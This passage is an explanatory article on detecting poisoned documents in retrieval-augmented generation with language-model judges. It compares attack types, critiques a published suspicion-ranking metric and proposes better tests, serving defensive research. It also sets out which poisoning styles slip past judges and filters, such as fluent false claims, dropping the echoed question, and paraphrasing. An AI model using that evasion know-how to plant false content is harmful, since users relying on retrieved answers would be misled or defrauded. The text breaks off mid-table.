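# Using language models to rank retrieved documents by suspicion of poisoning

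## What does it mean to rank retrieved documents by suspicion of poisoning?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents fetched from a collection. Chatbots, search assistants and company help desks use it to draw on news, internal files or medical literature that the model did not see in training. Because the answers depend on the collection, anyone who can add a document to it can influence them. A document planted for that purpose is called poisoned. One proposed check gives the fetched documents, unlabelled, to a language model acting as a judge and asks it to rank them from most to least likely to be poisoned.

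### How a planted document reaches the answer

The operator of a RAG system first builds a collection of documents, often with software that automatically copies pages from forums, code repositories and social media. When a user asks a question, a program called the retriever turns it into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with similar lists for every document, and returns the k closest documents. The number k is adjustable. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) mostly used 5, while *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) used 50. The system then puts those k documents and the question into one prompt, and a language model writes the answer.

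A poisoned document can do damage only if the retriever selects it and the answering model then relies on it over the legitimate documents retrieved with it. Both happen often in experiments. Chen and colleagues added one poisoned document at a time to a collection of about 40,000 biomedical texts. The most effective kind ranked in the top five for 76% of questions, and when it did, the answering model gave the planted answer 78% of the time. That model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, but the stronger GPT-5 also repeated false claims from a staged news site in the two cases the team describes.

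The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* records a traveller who looked for a cruise line's customer service number and reportedly got a fraudulent one from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The traveller called it, gave credit card details to an impostor and later found $768 in false charges. According to TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*, scammers can repeat such a number across websites and forums until it passes for a genuine one, and reporters found the same number listed for other cruise operators. Planting false information does not always work. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes researchers who posted about an invented concept. Four AI search tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

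Suppose an assistant fetches ten pages for the hotline question, nine genuine and one fraudulent. These ten are the candidate set, the documents given to the judge together. The judge runs after retrieval and before answering, so the system can withhold a suspicious page from the answering model.

### Four kinds of poisoned text

Some poisoned documents contain runs of scrambled tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), with half-words, stray punctuation and unrelated terms in no grammatical order. A person who opened such a document would probably think the file was corrupted.

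Other poisoned documents read normally except at the top, where the user's question appears word for word, followed by a short paragraph with the wrong phone number. This sign is called question containment, and it is very common in research collections. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning and confirmed that 8 used poisoned documents containing the question. In one released set, they found the question in all 500 poisoned texts and in none of the 9,500 clean ones. The sign is less reliable in real collections, since an honest help page that lists frequent questions may also contain the user's question.

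A passage with an embedded command contains a sentence that tells the answering model what to reply. The rest of the page may be ordinary. Munir and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the poisoning they study, in which the text states a false fact but gives no instruction. The distinction matters because a judge who notices a command can see that the page is odd without knowing the cruise line's real number.

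That does not hold for a fluent passage with a false claim, which has complete sentences and a sensible layout but gives the wrong number. Kumar and Sahaym note that some of these passages are written as corrections or updates, as are many honest pages. The fraudulent hotline pages also seem to be fluent passages with false claims. To catch such a passage, a judge must already have the right answer or find it in the other candidates.

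These kinds of poisoned document overlap. A passage that opens with the user's question usually continues with a fluent false claim, and without its first line it would be hard to distinguish from one that contains only the false claim.

### Forms of judgement

The methods of asking a language model to judge documents come from research on search engines, where models reorder results by relevance. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) lists four: a yes-or-no judgement on one document, a preference between two, an ordered list, and a selection from a set. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) divides the use of language models as judges generally in nearly the same way, into judging one item, two items, or a list. To detect poisoning, the model is asked to judge how suspicious the documents are instead of how relevant.

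| Form of judgement | What the judge returns for ten candidates | Requests needed | Can it clear the whole set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on one document | Ten separate labels | 10 | Yes |
| Score for one document | Ten numbers | 10 | Yes, given a threshold |
| Choice between two | The more suspicious of each pair | 45 for every pair once | No |
| Ordering of the whole list | Places 1 to 10 | 1 | No |

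Chen and colleagues tried the yes-or-no form by giving GPT-4o mini a single document and asking whether it contained adversarial content. Munir and colleagues use a more elaborate version, in which a model answers the user's question from memory, summarises the relevant claim in one document, and then labels the pair compatible, contradictory or uncertain. The system drops the document only if the contradiction is strong and there is no sign of a legitimate update. It keeps the document if the model is unsure or the request fails.

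*Trustworthy RAG* (2026), for example, gives each document a probability of being poisoned, based on suspicious wording, odd layout, contradictions between the two halves of the text, contradictions with other documents, and distance in meaning from the rest of the set. It can then average these probabilities into one score for the whole set, with more weight on documents that match the question better. Unlike a ranking, this average doesn't show which documents are most suspicious. If nine equally weighted documents score 0.05 and a tenth scores 0.90, the average is 0.135, which looks reassuring even though one document is very probably poisoned.

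Scores contain more information than a ranking. Sorting ten documents by score produces a ranking, but the ranking does not show whether the top two scores were far apart or nearly equal. A ranking also always puts some document first, so a judge that must rank ten honest pages about the hotline will still name one as the most suspicious.

Ordering the whole list at once takes only one request and lets the judge compare the candidates directly. However, *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (2026) explains that rankings get worse on large lists, partly because models make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt. Developers therefore often have the model rank a few documents at a time, in overlapping groups, or repeatedly pick one document from a small set until the full list is ordered.

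### What "blind" hides

In a blind ranking, the judge receives the documents without labels showing which method produced each one. Chen and colleagues shuffle the documents and give them neutral names such as Doc1 and Doc2, then average the resulting ranks into a measure called Stealthiness Rank.

The judge still receives all the candidate documents together, with their wording, layout and length, and any agency, date or author the text mentions. It also receives them in some order, and shuffling randomizes that order without removing any effect it has. In Chen and colleagues' test, the instruction includes a warning that some documents may be poisoned and a list of typical signs, including garbled text and strange commands.

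The same instruction doesn't include the user's question, so a judge in this test can detect that a page begins with a question but can't check whether it is exactly the one the user asked.

Showing the model only a document's text suits an experiment on how much the text alone reveals, but it would deprive a working system of useful evidence. In the hotline case, the most useful fact about a page would be its web address, because the cruise line publishes its number on its own site. A system that fetched the page would normally have that address on record.

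### Measuring a ranking on ten candidates

Suppose the judge ranks the ten hotline pages and puts the fraudulent one third. The operator then flags some number of pages from the top of the list. Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the check catches, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned.

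| Pages flagged | Recall | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0% | 100% | 1 of 9 (11%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Top 2 | 0% | 100% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Top 3 | 100% | 0% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Top 5 | 100% | 0% | 4 of 9 (44%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The ranking is the same in every row, and only the operator's cut-off changes. Changing the cut-off is enough to catch the poisoned page that was otherwise missed, but it also flags two clean pages. With one poisoned page, recall can only be 0% or 100%; intermediate values appear when researchers pool many questions.

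A detector can have high precision but very low recall. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label documents one by one, its precision on passages that opened with a question was 100%, because it never flagged a clean document. But its recall was 1.1%, meaning it caught about one poisoned passage in ninety. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of documents that are poisoned, which was half in that test.

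AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of a ranking without using a cut-off. It is the chance that a random poisoned document gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing averages 0.5. In the example, the fraudulent page ranks above seven of the nine clean pages, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

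The general formula follows from counting. If a set of n documents contains one poisoned document, at place r, then n − r clean documents stand below it. There are n − 1 clean documents in all, and so

AUROC = (n − r)/(n − 1).

The formula gives 1 for first place and 0 for last place. A place means little without the size of the set, because third of five gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, whereas third of fifty gives about 0.96.

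A judge that guesses at random is equally likely to put the poisoned document at any rank. With ten candidates, it ranks the poisoned document first 1 time in 10. The document's expected rank among n candidates is (n + 1)/2, or 5.5 for ten, and putting 5.5 into the formula gives 4.5/9, or 0.5. These baselines assume one poisoned document per set. If five of the ten were poisoned, a guess would put a poisoned document first half the time, and if none were, every flag would be a false positive.

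Judges with the same average can differ in ways that matter to an operator. One judge might always rank the poisoned page second, while another ranks it first in 80% of cases and sixth in the other 20%. Both have an average place of 2 and an AUROC of about 0.89. An operator who removes only the top-ranked page would always remove a clean page and keep the poisoned one with the first judge, but would remove the poisoned page in 80% of cases with the second.

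A fixed score threshold can also fail even when the ranking stays good. Suppose poisoned pages usually score 0.9 and clean ones 0.1, and the operator flags everything above 0.5. If a new batch of poisoned pages scores 0.4, they still rank above the clean pages, but the system flags none of them. Kumar and Sahaym saw this in their own filter. On one altered set of medical documents, its AUROC was 0.953, yet it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents at its working threshold. With a threshold chosen to allow 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%. Of the 21 evaluations they surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use, so readers cannot tell what share of clean documents was wrongly flagged.

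A useful suspicion ranking places poisoned documents ahead of clean ones more often than chance would, even when the same documents arrive in a different sequence. It also shouldn't depend too heavily on one feature that can be removed. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt a published filter called RAGuard and deleted only the opening question from a set of poisoned passages. The filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%, so much of its earlier success had depended on that question, and a language model's ranking could depend on it too. The language model should also do better than human reviewers or simpler filters, since it takes much longer to run than such filters. In Munir and colleagues' system, a filter that looks for overlap between the question and the start of each document takes about 8 milliseconds per question, while checking documents with a language model adds 16 to 19 seconds.

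## How is a blind ranking run, and what does its score measure?

The Stealthiness Rank seems to be the only published score produced by asking a language model to rank a whole list of documents by suspicion. Chen and colleagues used it to test whether documents from their new poisoning method, MIRAGE (also the name of their paper), look less suspicious than those from six older methods. A defender instead wants to know whether a judge can pick a poisoned document out of a set of clean ones.

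### Running one trial

Each trial uses seven poisoned documents, one from each method. The documents are shuffled, given neutral names, and put into one prompt for the judge, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The judge is instructed to rank all seven from 1 (most suspicious) to 7 (least suspicious), without ties. It returns a short explanation of its ranking strategy, followed by a rank and a brief reason for each document.

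The team set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 0.3. That is low but not zero, so a second run on the same seven documents could produce a different order.

A method whose documents came fifth, sixth and seventh in three trials would have a Stealthiness Rank of 6. Chen and colleagues report these averages for BioASQ (biomedical texts), FinQA (financial documents) and the United States portion of TiEBe (news events). The genuine documents average about 1,500 characters in BioASQ, 4,000 in FinQA and 8,300 in TiEBe. To rank seven texts of typical TiEBe length, the judge would have to read about 58,000 characters.

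A different model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the MIRAGE documents, so the judge was not ranking its own prose. But OpenAI made both models, and their writing may have some stylistic features in common.

### What the judge is told

The prompt casts the judge as a security expert. Its warning that "some of these documents may have been poisoned" is an understatement, since all seven have been. The six signs of poisoning on its list are:

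- garbled text or broken grammar
- passages that look awkwardly inserted or stuck on
- contradictory statements or disjointed reasoning
- odd formatting, such as repeated patterns or an artificial layout
- unexpected commands in the text
- stiff, robotic or overly formal sentences

The prompt describes a normal document as natural and coherent, with a logical structure, a consistent style and professional formatting. A fluent passage with a false claim can fully meet that description. None of the listed signs concerns where a text came from or whether its claims are true. The sign about contradictions comes closest, but it seems to refer to contradictions within one document, which a well-written false passage need not contain.

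The paper describes the ranking in three ways that don't quite agree. In the main text, the judge ranks documents by fluency and coherence. In an appendix, it orders them from best to worst by naturalness and coherence, which would put the most natural document in place 1. The prompt, however, instructs the judge to rank documents by how likely they are to be poisoned, with the most suspicious in place 1. The results match the prompt's order, because the method that produces documents of scrambled tokens has average places between 1.6 and 1.9.

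Whether a judge ranks by fluency or by suspicion of poisoning hardly matters for scrambled text, which is both unnatural and suspicious. It matters more for a document with an embedded command. A sentence telling the answering model what to reply can be perfectly grammatical, so a judge of fluency might rank the document as natural, while a judge looking for poisoning has a specific reason to rank it as more suspicious. The published averages come from a judge looking for poisoning, so they do not measure writing quality.

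*CamoDocs* (2026) gives an idea of how much the judge loses by not seeing the user's question. Its simple filter drops any retrieved document containing a stretch of text whose similarity to the question is above 0.8. Three well-known attacks put the question into their documents, which makes them easy to flag. Genuine documents rarely match a full question so closely, so the filter does little harm to answers when there is no poisoning.

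Seeing the user's question might help a judge less in Chen and colleagues' test. They assume an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask, so the passages that open with a question use one that a language model wrote on the same subject. Its wording could differ from the user's, in which case a search for an exact match would miss the passage.

### The published ranks

Chen and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In the fact-level version, each poisoned document targets one claim, such as the result of an election. In the document-level version, each document changes several claims from the same source. The table gives the fact-level ranks, with the most suspicious methods first.

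| Method | How its documents look | BioASQ | FinQA | TiEBe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Scrambled tokens throughout | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| DIGA | Garbled text | 2.08 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| CorpusPoisoning | Text with scrambled tokens | 2.31 | 3.15 | 3.10 |
| Prompt Injection | A command to the answering model | 4.67 | 4.80 | 4.97 |
| PoisonedRAG-B | A question, then fluent false text | 5.79 | 5.10 | 5.31 |
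| PARADOX | Fluent false text | 5.67 | 5.58 | 5.67 |
| MIRAGE | Fluent false text | 5.64 | 5.76 | 5.54 |
| Total | | 28.01 | 27.99 | 28.01 |

An average rank is easier to interpret as the share of competing documents that the judge found more suspicious. For MIRAGE, whose average rank on BioASQ is 5.64, that share is about 77% (4.64 out of 6). For GCG, it is 14%.

The largest gap is between the three garbled methods and the four readable ones. If the judge always ranked the three garbled documents as the most suspicious, their places would add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. On BioASQ, the average places for GCG, DIGA and CorpusPoisoning add up to 6.24. The extra 0.24 is the average number of pairs per trial in which the judge ranked a readable document as more suspicious than a garbled one. Each trial has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one garbled and one readable document, so the judge ranked the garbled document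 as more suspicious in about 98% of them. The same calculation gives 94% for FinQA and 96% for TiEBe.

Among the readable methods, PoisonedRAG-B scores highest on BioASQ, MIRAGE on FinQA and PARADOX on TiEBe. The top three on BioASQ are within 0.15 of a place of each other, and a rerun might not reproduce that gap. Chen and colleagues say that MIRAGE keeps a rank above 5.6 in this version, but its TiEBe score is 5.54. They also say that CorpusPoisoning has the lowest rank, at about 2.3, but GCG and DIGA score lower in every column.

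In the document-level version, MIRAGE has the highest rank in all three collections, at 5.77 on BioASQ, 5.83 on FinQA and 5.44 on TiEBe. On TiEBe, it leads PoisonedRAG-B by only 0.04.

### Why the ranks add up to 28

A strict ordering of seven documents uses each place once, and

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 28.

If the judge saw only the seven documents in the table, their places must total 28 in every trial, so their average places must also total 28. The three columns total 28.01, 27.99 and 28.01. Rounding can explain these differences, because rounding seven figures to two decimal places can move a total by up to 0.035.

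The ranking involved no clean documents. The average places of the seven poisoned documents total 28, the sum of places one through seven. If the list had also included one clean document, the eight places would add up to 36, and the poisoned documents' averages would total 28 only if the clean document came eighth in every trial. That would be surprising for a judge that had to tell clean text from fluent false text. The paper's appendix also describes the list as the full set of poisoned documents from the seven methods.

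The document-level columns for BioASQ and FinQA pass the same check, with totals of 28.01 and 28.00. TiEBe's column totals 27.68, a shortfall of 0.32 that rounding cannot explain. The cause could be a misprint, or trials in which the judge gave two documents the same place despite the instruction. The figures don't show which entry is wrong, so MIRAGE's 0.04 lead in that column means very little.

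### What the score leaves open

The ranks always add up to the same total, so one method can move up only if others move down. The average rank across the seven methods is always 4, whether every document is obviously corrupt or none would raise suspicion in a real collection.

A method's score also depends on which other methods are in the ranking. If the researchers added an eighth method whose documents always came first, every other method's rank would rise by 1, although its documents had not changed. If they instead removed the three methods that produce garbled documents, and the judge kept the remaining documents in the same order, MIRAGE's average rank on BioASQ would fall from 5.64 out of seven to between 2.64 and 2.88 out of four, where the middle rank is 2.5. Much of MIRAGE's apparently high score therefore comes from being ranked against garbled documents.

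Two imaginary judges show why the score cannot measure detection. Each ranks the seven poisoned documents, three garbled and four readable, along with three clean ones. Both judges put the garbled documents in places 1 to 3. The first then puts the readable poisoned documents in places 4 to 7 and the clean ones last, for a perfect AUROC of 1. The second puts the clean documents in places 4 to 6 and the readable poisoned ones last. Of the 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one poisoned and one clean document, the second judge correctly orders only the nine that include a garbled document. Its AUROC is therefore 9/21, or 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

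If both judges put the seven poisoned documents in the same relative order, removing the clean documents gives the judges identical Stealthiness Ranks. Yet the first judge catches every poisoned document, while the second ranks clean documents as more suspicious than most of the poisoned ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude from these ranks that human and automated reviewers cannot distinguish MIRAGE's documents from benign ones. The ranks cannot support that claim because the ranking included no clean documents. The relevant experiments are their yes-or-no test and their perplexity measurements, which do include them.

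Without clean documents, the judge also has no accurate page to compare with a false one. If the seven documents all promote the same false claim, as they probably do in the fact-level version, they appear to confirm one another.

The score can show which poisoned documents stand out among others. This helps in choosing attacks to test a defence, because a defence that catches only GCG and DIGA has caught only the documents that this judge ranked most suspicious.

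### How other studies ask about suspicion

Most related studies have the judge rate each text separately. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) examines poisoned training instructions, not retrieved documents, but its method would apply to both. GPT-4 reads one instruction at a time and scores it from 1 to 5 based on rare or nonsensical words, fluency, relevance to the topic and whether anything seems oddly placed. The researchers then convert the score to a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt calls this a "Suspicious Score", but a higher value means that the text is harder to notice, so the direction is easy to misread, as with the Stealthiness Rank.

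*AIP* (2025) asks GPT-4o simpler questions, such as whether a text is meaningless, unintelligible or gibberish. Corpus Poisoning and Prompt Injection both received a naturalness score of 0, a tie that a strict ranking would not allow. In Chen and colleagues' BioASQ ranking, attacks with the same names are more than two places apart, although the two studies may not have used similar texts. An advantage of separate scores is that a document's score doesn't depend on what else the researchers test.

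That advantage disappears if researchers rescale the scores against one another. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) measures the average perplexity of each attack's documents, normalises it across all attacks, and inverts it so that fluent text scores higher. An attack's score then depends partly on the other attacks, as it does in the Stealthiness Rank.

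Some studies give the judge more context. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) shows a model the user's question, the system's answer and one retrieved text. The model must decide whether the text is meant to produce that answer, whether or not the answer is correct. This works when an investigation starts from an answer known to be wrong, but it would fail as a routine check because a genuine page with the right phone number also leads the system to its answer.

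Studies with human judges mostly use ratings too. In *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), three annotators compared three attacks on the same targets, using only the 66 cases in which all three attacks had succeeded. They marked the answering model's reasoning as natural or unnatural and rated each document on a five-point scale. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) had ten annotators rate 600 documents in random order, 150 of them benign and 450 from three attacks. Including benign documents makes the results much easier to interpret because it shows how often the same annotators flag honest text.

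The pilot experiment in *BiRD* (2026) mixes five poisoned documents with the 20 most relevant benign ones for each question, then counts how often a poisoned document appears at each place in the ranking. Retrievers produce these rankings by relevance, but a language model judge could rank the same mixture by suspicion. Random ranking would put a poisoned document in any given place 20% of the time, which gives a baseline for the counts.

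*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes a game in which a defender judges whole sets of documents. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves one set from the clean collection and another after adding poisoned passages. The defender wins by correctly telling a corrupted set from a benign one, without access to the rest of the collection. Unlike a forced ordering, this tests whether a defence can recognise a benign set. The published results include only attacks that had already succeeded against an undefended system.

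Ranking may still be a good way to elicit judgments. *Comparative Separation* (2026) describes a long line of research, starting with the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which people judged more consistently when they compared two items than when they rated each one directly. Because those studies tested people comparing pairs, it is an open question whether the finding extends to a language model ordering ten documents. To find out, researchers would have to have a model both rank and rate the same sets of documents, with clean documents included.

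### A ranking that would measure detection

Such a test could keep most of Chen and colleagues' procedure, including the shuffling, the neutral names and the reason given for each rank. The main change would be that each set might contain ten documents retrieved for one question, with none, one or two of them poisoned. The researchers would not tell the judge how many were poisoned.

Each set should contain only one type of poisoned document. If a set contains both a garbled text and a fluent false passage, the judge will usually rank the garbled text first, which pushes the fluent passage down, as happened in the MIRAGE ranking. A set with one fluent false passage and nine clean documents directly tests whether the judge can find that passage.

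The clean documents should cover the same topic as the poisoned one. Otherwise, the judge could succeed by choosing whichever document seems out of place. If the clean documents include the genuine version of the poisoned text, the two nearly identical documents would stand out, and a judge could do well just by guessing between them. It would be better to include the genuine version in only some sets and to report the results with and without it separately.

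Differences in length can also distort the score. Kumar and Sahaym found one published evaluation in which the poisoned documents had between 119 and 162 words while the clean ones were fixed at 100. Counting words was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.999. A language model might rank such documents almost perfectly without using their content. The safest remedy is to select clean documents of similar length. Adding filler to even out the lengths creates a new difference between the groups, and Kumar and Sahaym found that some filters' results varied greatly with the kind of filler. Both groups should also go through the same clean-up, because leftover menus or copyright notices in only one would give the judge another irrelevant clue.

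The judge should produce a full ranking and a list of the documents it would flag. Its instructions must state plainly that it can answer "none" for the list. A judge that always answered "none" would never flag a clean document, so researchers must report its results on clean sets alongside its results on poisoned ones.

| Poisoned documents in a set of ten | What to count | Result of a random ranking |
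|---|---|---|
| None | How often the judge flags nothing | Not applicable |
| One | How often it comes first, and its average place | First in 10% of sets; average place 5.5 |
| Two | How often they take the first two places | 1 in 45 sets (2.2%) |

In the last row, only one of the 45 possible pairs is the poisoned pair.

Each set should go to the judge in several orders. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that language models' comparisons are affected by presentation order and can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A. With ten documents, the researchers could repeatedly move the first document to the end of the list until every document has been in every position once, which takes ten requests per set instead of one. If the budget doesn't allow this, three or four random orders would at least show which sets have a top-ranked document that keeps changing.

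Half of the runs should include the user's question and half should not. If a judge finds passages that open with a question only in the runs that include the user's question, it is probably relying on the match between the two questions. Running the same sets with and without the six signs in the prompt would show how much the ranking depends on those signs.

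## Which poisoned documents do models recognise, and by what signs?

Given only a document's text, language models recognise almost all garbled documents but almost no fluent false ones. Most of the evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no test, which included both clean and poisoned documents.

### Labelling documents one at a time

GPT-4o mini labelled documents from BioASQ, the biomedical collection. The prompt described four signs: embedded commands; unusual formatting, repetition or garbled text; misleading or contradictory content; and patterns suggesting someone had generated the text to exploit the system. The model output yes or no with an explanation of two or three sentences.

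| Type of document | Recall | Retrieved in the top five | Retrieved and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (scrambled tokens) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DIGA (garbled text) | 100% | 0.8% | 0% |
| CorpusPoisoning (text with scrambled tokens) | 86.4% | 66.0% | 9.0% |
| Prompt Injection (a command) | 27.6% | 59.6% | 43.2% |
| MIRAGE (fluent false text) | 2.6% | 75.7% | 73.7% |
| PoisonedRAG-B (a question, then fluent false text) | 1.1% | 69.6% | 68.8% |
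| PARADOX (fluent false text) | 0.6% | 38.8% | 38.6% |

The last column is the share the retriever selected multiplied by the share the judge missed. This calculation assumes that the judge misses retrieved documents as often as it misses the rest.

GPT-4o mini raised no false alarms. If the test included 1,000 clean documents, matching the 1,000 trials in the main experiments, the true false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%, since the usual 95% upper limit is 3/n when no errors occur in n trials. That figure applies to edited scientific prose, and scanned forms or forum posts could produce many more false alarms.

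The judge was best at recognising documents that the retriever would rarely have passed to the answering model anyway. On BioASQ, the retriever never put a GCG document in the top five, and it put a DIGA document there for fewer than 1 question in 100. CorpusPoisoning was the only garbled type for which the judge made much difference, since two thirds of its documents would otherwise have reached the answering model. These rates vary by collection, and on FinQA the retriever selected DIGA documents for 36% of questions.

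A model can also recognise a sign when asked about it but fail to act on it during another task. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the answering model and warned it to ignore embedded commands, to be careful with garbled or oddly formatted documents, and to prefer consistent sources. When the retriever had selected a CorpusPoisoning document, the warning reduced the share of answers that followed the document only from 38% to 29%, although the same model had labelled 86% of such documents as adversarial. The share fell from 39% to 35% for Prompt Injection and from 78% to 73% for MIRAGE. A separate judging step therefore seems to make better use of the visible signs than a warning to the answering model.

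### Two judges, nearly the same order

GPT-5 mini's blind ranking and GPT-4o mini's labels put the seven types in almost the same order on BioASQ. Spearman's correlation measures this kind of agreement. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of types and d is the difference between a type's two places.

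| Type | Place in the blind ranking | Place by recall | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| DIGA | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| CorpusPoisoning | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt Injection | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MIRAGE | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| PARADOX | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| PoisonedRAG-B | 7 | 6 | 1 |

GCG and DIGA tie for first place by recall, so each gets a rank of 1.5. The squared rank differences add up to 2.5, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 15/336, or about 0.955.

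Most of the agreement about the seven types comes from a rough division into three groups: garbled text, commands and fluent text. Suppose two judges agreed on those groups but ordered the types within each group at random. The squared rank differences would sum to 4 on average for the three garbled types and 4 for the three fluent ones, giving an average correlation of 0.86. If the judges ordered both groups in opposite ways, the correlation would still be 0.71. Among the three fluent types alone, the actual correlation is 0.5, but three items are too few to support a conclusion.

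The basic order isn't a side effect of forcing a model to rank everything, because a judge that could call every document clean produced it too. But the two judges are hardly independent. OpenAI made both models, both prompts named garbled text, odd formatting, contradictions and commands as signs, and neither prompt included the user's question. Their agreement also can't establish that these signs separate poisoned documents from clean ones in other collections.

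The correlation also doesn't show the size of the gaps. Prompt Injection and MIRAGE are next to each other in both orders and only about one place apart in average rank, yet GPT-4o mini caught Prompt Injection's commands about ten times as often as MIRAGE's documents.

### The six signs

Garbled text is by far the best-supported sign, with recall between 86% and 100%. GPT-5 mini ranked CorpusPoisoning documents as less suspicious on FinQA and TiEBe, where documents are longer, than on BioASQ. This is perhaps because scrambled words make up a smaller part of a long document, although the collections differ in other ways too. Much harmless text also looks garbled, including scans with recognition errors, PDFs whose columns have run together, tables flattened into strings of numbers, and lists of gene names. Second-language writing usually has milder faults, such as missing articles, but a judge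 could still treat it as suspicious because the ranking prompt names broken grammar as a sign.

GPT-4o mini caught only 1.1% of PoisonedRAG-B documents, even though the question that opens each one should look awkwardly inserted. GPT-5 mini ranked them as the least suspicious type on BioASQ, although its prompt mentioned awkward insertion. Perhaps the question reads like a heading. Help pages, interviews and study guides often begin with a question too, and many web pages have adverts or cookie notices in the middle of an article. A judge that reacted strongly to insertion would flag many of these pages.

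Neither test isolates the effect of odd formatting, because none of the seven types differs from clean text mainly in its layout. FinQA's financial reports are full of tables, so they would have been a good place to look for false alarms, but the yes-or-no test covered only BioASQ. Price lists, computer code and legal boilerplate also have the repeated patterns that the ranking prompt describes as suspicious.

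Contradictions can reveal a poisoned document only if it contains some. Even when instructed to look for misleading or contradictory content, GPT-4o mini flagged at most 2.6% of the fluent false documents, which can be consistent throughout. Honest documents also often contain apparent contradictions. A review article presents opposing findings, a correction repeats the error it corrects, and a news story may keep its first casualty count above the revised one.

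The evidence that models recognise poisoned documents by the commands in them is moderate. Both judges ranked planted commands between garbled and fluent text for suspicion, and GPT-5 mini did so in all three collections. But GPT-4o mini missed 72% of them, although commands were the first sign listed in its instructions, perhaps partly because the examples there were blunt orders to the model, whereas the planted sentences were requests for a particular answer to a particular question. Harmless documents can contain commands too. Manuals, recipes and dosage leaflets consist mostly of commands to a human reader, and articles about computer security may quote a malicious command in full. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes earlier work on detectors that are oversensitive to such trigger words and need a second, word-by-word check to reduce false alarms.

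Artificial style is the sign with the weakest support. GPT-4o mini flagged 2.6% of the MIRAGE documents and 0.6% of the PARADOX documents, though language models wrote both sets. Even reliable detection of machine-written prose would reveal little about poisoning, because so many honest writers now use language models. Chen and colleagues, for example, report using GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to edit the grammar and style of their paper. Press releases, translations and careful writing in a second language can also seem stiff or overly formal.

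Rewriting the documents before the judge reads them removes the surface signs. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased the retrieved documents, answers followed CorpusPoisoning documents 46% of the time, up from 38%, presumably because the paraphrase made the false claim easier to read. Systems that summarise or tidy documents should therefore run the judge on the originals.

### Stated reasons and controlled edits

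Both of Chen and colleagues' prompts ask the judge to explain its judgement. These explanations can help a human reviewer find the suspicious passage, but they are weak evidence of what caused the judgement. The prompt supplies a list of signs, and the judge can cite one that fits the document even if that sign had no effect on the document's rank.

To find out what moves a judge, researchers have to change one feature, leave everything else alone, and ask again. Take a page with a cruise line's hotline number. It can have the genuine number or a false one, and it can open with the user's question or not. Suppose a judge gave the four versions these suspicion scores, which are invented:

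| | No opening question | Opening question |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine number | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| False number | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The opening question raises the judge's score by 0.40, while the false number raises it by only 0.05. Even so, the judge might explain its score for the version in the bottom right by saying that the contact details look wrong. This judge would flag an honest help page that opens with the question far more readily than a fraudulent page without it.

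A fair comparison would replace the opening question with a neutral sentence of about the same length. In a ranking, the other candidate documents and their order must also stay the same.

Kumar and Sahaym made an edit of this kind when they deleted the opening question, but they tested a filter rather than a language model's suspicion. Cui and Liu use a related method to trace a wrong answer to a few words. Their system records the documents and the prompt behind the answer, masks a suspected passage, and runs the answering model again. If the wrong answer disappears, the masked passage probably contributed to it. The passage that changed the answer may not look suspicious, since a hotline number can change an answer completely without looking strange. The same masking could be used on a judge, measuring the change in its suspicion score instead of the change in the answer.

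*CamoDocs* tested a similar case by making a second version of its planted documents that differed only in having the user's question at the top. It ran both versions through several defences, including a language model that looked for malicious content.

### When the judge also sees the question

That language model was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety-tuned OpenAI model from 2025. It read each retrieved document together with the user's question and replied with one word, accept or reject. Its instructions were to reject any document that was irrelevant to the question or malicious, with contradictory statements, suspicious instructions or text that someone appeared to have inserted to manipulate the answer.

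The table shows how often the answering model, Llama 3.1 8B, still gave the planted answer on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The perplexity filter's threshold was so loose that the filter serves as a rough baseline. The question check is the text comparison that drops any document containing a close match to the user's question.

| Planted documents | Number per question | Loose perplexity filter | Language model filter | Question check |
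|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG: the question, then fluent false text | 10 | 65.1% | 60.0% | 7.6% |
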